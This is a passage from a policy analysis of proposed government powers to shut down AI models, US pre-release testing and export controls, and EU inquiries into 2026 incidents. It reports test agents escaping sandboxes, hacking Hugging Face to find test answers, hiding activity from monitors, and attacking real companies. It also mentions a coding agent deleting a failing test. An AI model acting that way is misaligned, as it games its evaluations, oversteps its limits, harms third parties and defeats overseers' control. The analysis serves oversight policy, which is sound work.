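- the system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
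- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control

The rule on hiding is much broader than California's rule on deception because it applies even without an increase in catastrophic risk. But the bill lets the government order a shutdown only after something has gone wrong, whereas section 8 lets it act on a risk alone.

The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June episode and the Hugging Face hack, but it is doubtful that the bill covers either. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models left their sandbox, but the bill's text does not settle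 this. In the June episode, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, which does not clearly match any of the bill's four kinds of incident.

### The Senate draft and the Risk Evaluation Act

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar negotiated the Senate draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, but the negotiators had not settled the extent of this power. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to ask companies for proof of reasonable precautions. Asking for proof would put more of the burden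 on developers than section 8 does.

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who saw this as the only viable bill before 2027. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would give the government the least power of the four to stop a model. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. If the tests went badly, the department could describe the risks and recommend containment measures, but it could not forbid the release. The programme would end after seven years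 unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote a year after they introduced the bill.

Newer bills have made some of this out of date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three under consideration in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

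### Finding and stopping every copy

A developer can fully comply with a shutdown order only if it knows where its model is running. A popular model runs as many copies, often in several data centres and sometimes on another company's cloud service. The company's own researchers may also have copies for experiments. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to keep a register of every stored copy of a model's weights, but neither section 8 nor the kill switch bill expressly requires one. Without a register, a developer could honestly confirm that it had shut a model down while a forgotten copy kept running. The kill switch bill does require Homeland Security to verify each shutdown, for instance by inspecting the site or the system's records.

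Programs that a model has started may also keep running after the model is shut down. An agent might have installed a program on another company's server or scheduled a job to run overnight, and neither would need further output from the model. The developer would need logs of the agent's actions to find these programs and jobs, and some of the machines would belong to other people.

An abrupt shutdown can also harm customers. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, for example, losing it could delay care. A developer can limit this damage by switching customers to an older model, but only if that model is ready, can do the job and does not have the same flaw. Partial orders help only if the developer can separate the dangerous uses from the rest. Anthropic could not do this in June, so a restriction on some users became a suspension for all of them.

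### From first alert to complete stop

Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox and starts copying its weights to an outside server. The weights take up 2 terabytes, and the agent sends them at only 200 megabits per second to avoid attention. At this speed, the copy takes about 22 hours. The table compares a developer that monitors its agents continuously with one that reviews their logs once a day. All the times are assumed.

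| Step | Time needed | With continuous monitoring | With daily log review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor or reviewer raises an alert | | Hour 1 | Hour 16 |
| Staff confirm it and call the Commerce Department | 3 hours | Hour 4 | Hour 19 |
| The Secretary issues a provisional order without notice | 8 hours | Hour 12 | Hour 27 |
| The developer stops every copy it runs | 2 hours | Hour 14 | Hour 29 |

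With continuous monitoring, the developer stops the agent about eight hours before it finishes copying, but with daily review, the agent finishes before the Secretary issues the order. The developer can then shut down its own systems but not the outside copy. The steps after the alert take 13 hours, so the order can stop the agent in time only if the alert comes within about nine hours of the escape. If the agent deceives the monitor, there may be no alert.

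The reporting deadline is 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act and 15 days under the kill switch bill. Both are far too long for an emergency like this, because a developer could meet either deadline and still report the escape after the weights were gone.

If the developer acted without waiting for an order, it would finish the shutdown at hour 6 with continuous monitoring and at hour 21 with daily review, just in time. For fast incidents, requiring companies to be able to stop their models, as the kill switch bill does, therefore seems more useful than letting officials order them to. A stronger rule could require software to cut an agent's network connection as soon as a monitor raises an alert, before staff confirm it. False alarms would be tolerable if each one paused a single agent for a few minutes, but not if it took down a service with millions of users.

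Government orders are better suited to slower dangers, such as a way around a model's safeguards that criminals could exploit for weeks. They are also needed if a developer sees the danger and refuses to stop.

### Released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, users can copy the model, modify it, and run it on their own hardware without any connection to the developer. The developer usually has no list of these users and no way to switch off their copies. Stolen weights present the same problem, and the thief is also trying to avoid being found.

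The law cannot easily stop people from running copies of a model they have already downloaded. An order under section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. It would not normally bind an unrelated person who already has the weights. Even if an order covered everyone, officials would have to find thousands of private copies, many of them abroad. American authorities would have still less power over models that foreign companies release. An account posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu describes a debate over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which are catching up with American ones.

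The government therefore has to act before the weights are public. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, an open-source release counts as deployment, so a developer would have to join the testing programme first. The Secretary could also use Section 8 to block a planned release, but only if they already had evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Objections and safeguards

Some critics oppose any government control of this kind. House Speaker Mike Johnson says AI companies can regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls even the Risk Evaluation Act a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it combines demands for information with penalties. Supporters reply that reliable controls help the industry.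 Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, whose statement accompanies the kill switch bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets.

A narrower objection is to how long such a power should last. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power in the Senate draft, according to a Punchbowl report summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Section 8's expiry dates partly address this objection. The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer meets the order's conditions, and must respond within 14 days to a request to lift it. The kill switch bill has no expiry date, so an order could stand until Homeland Security or a court ended it.

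The triggers are also vague. The kill switch bill's definition of loss of control could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, since nobody intended the agent to pursue that goal. The government's response must be "proportionate", so one deleted test would be unlikely to justify shutting down a model, but the company would still have to report the incident.

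Section 8 has a higher threshold because it covers only catastrophic risks, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading of that definition, a risk that exists today counts as imminent even if the disaster might be years away. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant technical methods that the department has published, but the bill does not require the department to publish any. Congress could improve the section by requiring the department to publish methods and by defining imminence by how soon the harm could occur.

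The kill switch bill has better safeguards against harm to dependent services than Section 8. When Homeland Security writes the shutdown rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and graduated measures such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup. Companies must also notify users of an order as far as practicable. Section 8 allows partial orders but does not require the Secretary to weigh the effects on users.

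Political misuse is harder to prevent, because the president appoints the officials who would issue the orders. A president could threaten a company that had criticised the government, or suspend the models of a favoured company's rival. Section 8 requires the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days and to publish final orders. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would constrain an administration, although it could try to avoid Section 8 by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export policy.

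The weakest point is the provisional order, which the Secretary would not have to publish. Courts could not review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional grounds, and the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. A company could therefore lose its main product for up to 45 days because one department decided to suspend it. The kill switch bill would let a company go to court at once, but orders under that bill would have no time limit. Congress could combine the two protections by keeping section 8's expiry dates and letting a judge review a provisional order within days, while the model stays suspended.

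## Pre-release testing by the United States government

Congress has not passed any of these bills, so federal officials can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees. CAISI has tested models on this basis for some time. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second, partly classified process, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers. Ten days later, his administration restricted Anthropic's models under export law, and other developers had to consider what might happen if they declined to cooperate.

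### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, having already reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of unreleased advanced models, but the total also includes other work because the agreements cover testing after release too.

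The tests concern capabilities and risks relevant to national security, mainly weapons and cyberattacks. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed. This lets testers see, for example, whether the model could write malicious code even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

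The public may now learn less from this work. The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carry out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order followed Anthropic's decision in April to limit Mythos to vetted organisations. If a model can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, early access gives defenders a head start over attackers. Much of the order therefore concerns defending computer systems. It includes a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches.

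The rules on testing are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
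2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model's cyber capabilities reach a threshold on the benchmark.
3. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

This threshold is based on what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But developers cannot easily predict the result of a classified test. The benchmark is also narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

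A draft from May, which the White House shelved, would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final limit is 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum of 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

The final version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult. This gives CAISI's parent department a role, although the order does not mention CAISI.

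Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the draft and the final order forbid this approach. Nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

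Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. The company says the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had approved the release.

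On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop exporting both models and to deny all foreign nationals access to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. According to Freifeld, who reported on a copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

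Anthropic disputed the technical basis for the restriction. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested other models on the tasks from the Amazon researchers' report, and that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. The researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small model Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

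Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Fable 5 should be compared with models already on the market. If criminals can get the same help from those models, restricting Fable 5 does little to stop them. However, a narrow way around the safeguards could be the first sign of a broader one, which might justify a short pause to investigate. Officials have not published enough of their evidence to show whether this was their reasoning.

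The dispute also showed that there was no agreed standard for when a bypass is serious enough for a government to act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on added capability.

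On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. According to the company, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

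### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

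American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 online sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology, since the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign company might use the answers to train its own model. The essay argues against this because the rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release.

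Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Members of Congress objected to the procedure too. In a letter to the Commerce Department, they asked whether it had followed the consultation and public notice process required for controls on emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the department's letter had not needed an interagency review. He said the department had acted on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes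 such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). CAISI's findings can therefore contribute to a decision to restrict a model, even though CAISI cannot restrict one itself.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but had not published it by mid-October. Officials presented it to selected companies on 4 August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely partly on memory. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

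According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It exempts models with openly available weights. This is a large gap, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall.

During the review, which can last 30 days, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration would participate. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

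Testing the final version of a model gives more accurate results, because further training can add abilities that an early test would miss. But by that stage the developer may have been running the model internally for months. The models in the Hugging Face hack escaped during OpenAI's own testing, so a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the escape. A September Axios article, also titled *Scoop* (2026), reports that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. One source said the framework's definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

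The secrecy has drawn criticism from both left and right. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition from both sides that wants the White House to publish the text, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will not know the criteria, the participating companies or the trusted partners.

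If the benchmark were public, developers could train models to do well or badly on its questions, and its detailed attack scenarios might help criminals. These are good reasons to keep it secret, but they do not apply to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and how a company can challenge the result. The government could publish those rules and keep the test questions classified.

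### Voluntary testing or de facto licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had argued this at greater length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. Conner concedes that no single step created a licence, but he argues that the administration now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use the model.

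Conner's main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner thinks OpenAI complied with Anthropic's experience in mind.

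A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' model releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. The order's ban on mandatory licensing supports this position, and no federal rule requires developers to get approval before releasing a model in the United States.

Statements by other officials have weakened the denial. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kessler told Congress that his bureau can restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypasses the order's process, and that companies now know this, according to S&P Global. If refusing the review can lead to export controls,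 the review is not voluntary in practice.

Conner's label therefore seems fair for the summer of 2026, although it rests mainly on two companies' experiences within a month. In some ways developers had less protection than under a licensing system, which would normally have published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers and, according to Reuters' source, received approval, but still lost its main new product for almost three weeks.

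Secret criteria also make favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic had some reason to doubt that officials would treat it the same as its competitors, because it was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

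Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Conner similarly wants Congress to create a temporary power with judicial review. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar power, though courts could not promptly review the first 45-day order.

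### Testing capability and testing control

Pre-release tests can assess a model's ability to cause harm, its developer's ability to keep it under control, or how well safeguards stop people from misusing it.

| Kind of test | What testers might do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tell a model without safeguards to break into a practice network | Whether the model can do it when asked |
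| Misuse safeguards | Try to trick the public version into helping with an attack | How hard it is for a user to get that help |
| Control | Give the model ordinary work behind restrictions and monitors, or have it actively try to defeat them | Whether it breaks the rules, and whether the safeguards stop it |

Capability tests and control tests can give very different results for the same model. A model that is highly skilled at hacking might never attack anything without instructions, while a less skilled one might routinely ignore restrictions that get in the way of its work. Removing safeguards is sensible in a capability test, but it also removes much of what a control test examines.

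Control tests usually also require more evidence. One successful break-in shows that a model has the ability. But suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions in one ordinary task out of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing this once, testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks, or 1,000 a day for a 30-day review. A popular model handling a million similar tasks a day would make about 100 such attempts daily. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in normal use.

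Testers can avoid waiting for rare misbehaviour by instructing a model to act as an adversary and measuring how often it beats the safeguards. This tests how strong the safeguards are, but does not measure how often the model would misbehave on its own.

The American programme mainly tests capability. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, and CAISI tests capabilities and, in Fable 5's case, safeguards against misuse. Neither the order nor CAISI's announcement mentions testing whether a developer's monitors would catch a model that tries to evade them, or whether staff could shut it down. Classified tests may go further. The framework's reported rules on storage and access logs would help protect a model from theft and careless employees, but the reports don't suggest that anyone checks whether those rules could contain the model itself.

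Capability tests still provide some evidence about control. A model that cannot break out of even a weak sandbox is unlikely to escape by hacking, even if it tries. Once a model can break into well-defended networks, the developer instead needs evidence that its containment and monitoring work. The government could request a control test of every model that passes its benchmark's threshold. At present, the main consequence of a high score under the order is an offer of early access to the government and its partners, which helps them fix software flaws but does not make the model easier to control.

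### Making the tests mandatory

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has reviewed a proposal to make CAISI testing mandatory. The proposal would not let CAISI block a release, and its testing deadline would favour the developer. By contrast, developers can currently formally decline a test, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict a model anyway.

Mandatory tests would give the government information about companies that do not currently take part in testing, and a tester with no power to block releases would be less able to favour one company over another. The weakness is that after a bad result, CAISI would have to either persuade the developer to wait or ask another authority to intervene. Without a law like the FRONTIER Act, that authority might again have to rely on export controls.

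If a developer can release its model when the testing deadline passes, it has little reason to help testers who fall behind, and it might benefit from providing access or technical support slowly. Congress could start the testing period only when CAISI confirms that it has working access to the model, and extend the period for delays the developer causes. Congress could also set separate periods for capability and control tests. Otherwise, testers under time pressure will probably do the capability tests first, since they already know how to run them, and may never reach the control tests.

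## The test escapes of summer 2026 and the first EU inquiries

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Both companies had removed some safeguards, as is usual in capability tests. Nobody was injured. The European Commission has since questioned both companies under its new powers, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened.

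### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI published most of the details on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. An internal research model, which the company never planned to release, caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, played a smaller part. Both were working as agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

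The problems began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not grasp their significance.

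OpenAI then missed two better chances to stop the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Security staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

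Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, running code on dozens of its servers and downloading four private code repositories. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. A few refused to join in, and one described the hacking as "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought.

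Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on its network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. They connected this activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, told the company, and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

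The alert on 19 July came 54 days after the agents first had internet access and 11 days after they regained it. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and tried to reach the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached had not noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

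Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup and the connection was open. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The models then attacked real systems while looking for a fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside machines, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

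In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said about itself.

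Anthropic disclosed the incidents admirably quickly, within a week of finding them, but its first explanation was too generous to its models. Early incident reports can therefore mislead regulators who rely on them, so it makes sense that the EU Code requires a later report with a root cause analysis.

### What the companies told the authorities

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. An unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public. California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

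In May, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI finds that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and that the company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. The company may have reported the Hugging Face breach mainly because the victim had already made it public.

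### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's powers to investigate developers took effect on 2 August, days after the disclosures. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Rules on procedure entered into force on 10 August and cover access to models, the choice of independent experts, and the steps that may lead to a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

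By early September the Commission had sent its first requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes this as the first reported use of the new powers. The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

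Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. These are sensible questions because they concern precautions a company can document, such as how it isolates a test and who watches it.

The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and the use of AI to improve AI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' account that the experts worried about poor security at leading companies and thought many incidents might be going unreported.

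*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced any proceedings. Opening them would not mean that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken the law.

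### Whether the research exemption covers pre-release tests

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny. He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes. His argument is strong on the wording, because companies place products on the market by supplying them to somebody, and OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone.

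A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Commission will not enforce the AI Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a better argument for changing the law than an interpretation of it. The exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model, and a model can harm companies in a market without having been placed on that market. The Commission could argue that a test that reaches real networks takes place in real-world conditions. However, the Act's rules on such testing address planned trials, and neither company planned for its models to attack third parties.

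The Commission has a better argument in OpenAI's case because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. OpenAI had released Sol two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is less clear that the model's tests took place before release. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data to a public page. LawAI argues that once Sol brings the incident within the Act, OpenAI's report must cover every model that played a significant role, including the research model. OpenAI could respond that the incident began before the release.

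This argument does not help the Commission against Anthropic, whose incidents all occurred in evaluations it runs before release. The Commission would need a broader theory, which some legal scholars support, that a developer must comply from the start of development if it intends to sell the model in the EU, although the authorities can't enforce the rules until launch. This theory fits the purpose of the model rules, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing and a developer that waited until release to start testing would learn of the dangers too late. According to Bloomberg's sources, one possible charge is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. But even the broader theory would not cover a research model that its developer never intends to sell.

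The breaches also came before the Commission could impose fines, as Tech Policy Press notes, so the companies could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission would have an easier case if it found failures that continued after 2 August, such as misleading answers to its requests or tests that resumed without proper isolation.

### A "serious incident" that injured nobody

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

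LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose. They added the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT but did not adapt the definition. Harm to property is the only part of it that could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face case, and "property" seems to mean physical objects in this context. Read literally, the Act does not require OpenAI to report that its agents broke into another company's servers.

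The Commission reads "serious incident" more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure, and the Code of Practice has a similar rule. LawAI defends this reading because incident reports are meant to inform regulators about systemic risks, which include cyberattacks. It also argues that the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording.

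Companies can reasonably answer that the legislature chose to define the term, and that neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. They can add that a company that could face a heavy fine should be able to find out from the Act what it has to report. This argument is less convincing from OpenAI and Anthropic, which committed to report serious cybersecurity breaches when they signed the Code, than from a company that refused to sign, such as Meta.

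The guidelines also leave it unclear whether the model must be the target of the breach. Their examples include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, which might suggest that only attacks on the model count. But they also mention self-exfiltration, in which the model itself takes the weights, and the Code covers any serious breach that a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to. An attack by a model therefore seems to qualify.

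Neither text specifies how bad a breach must be to count as serious. LawAI suggests considering how many agents took part (about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face), whether they overcame measures meant to isolate them, and whether they faked their records. The Commission could settle most of these questions by amending its guidelines, though a court could still prefer the literal definition.

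### One event under different reporting rules

Suppose an agent escapes from a pre-release test, enters another firm's network and copies some files. It injures nobody, causes no physical damage and does not try to deceive its developer. The developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, plans to sell it in the EU and has signed the Code. It learns of the intrusion nine days later, when the victim calls to complain.

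| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Deadline | Main reason or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not | None | The event caused none of the harms in the definition, and the research exemption may apply |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it, with the Code | Probably | 5 days after the developer becomes aware | The breach must be "serious", and the Act must cover pre-release tests |
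| California's SB 53 | No | None | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably | 72 hours after the developer learns the relevant facts | Loss of control needs no injury, but the bill does not define it |
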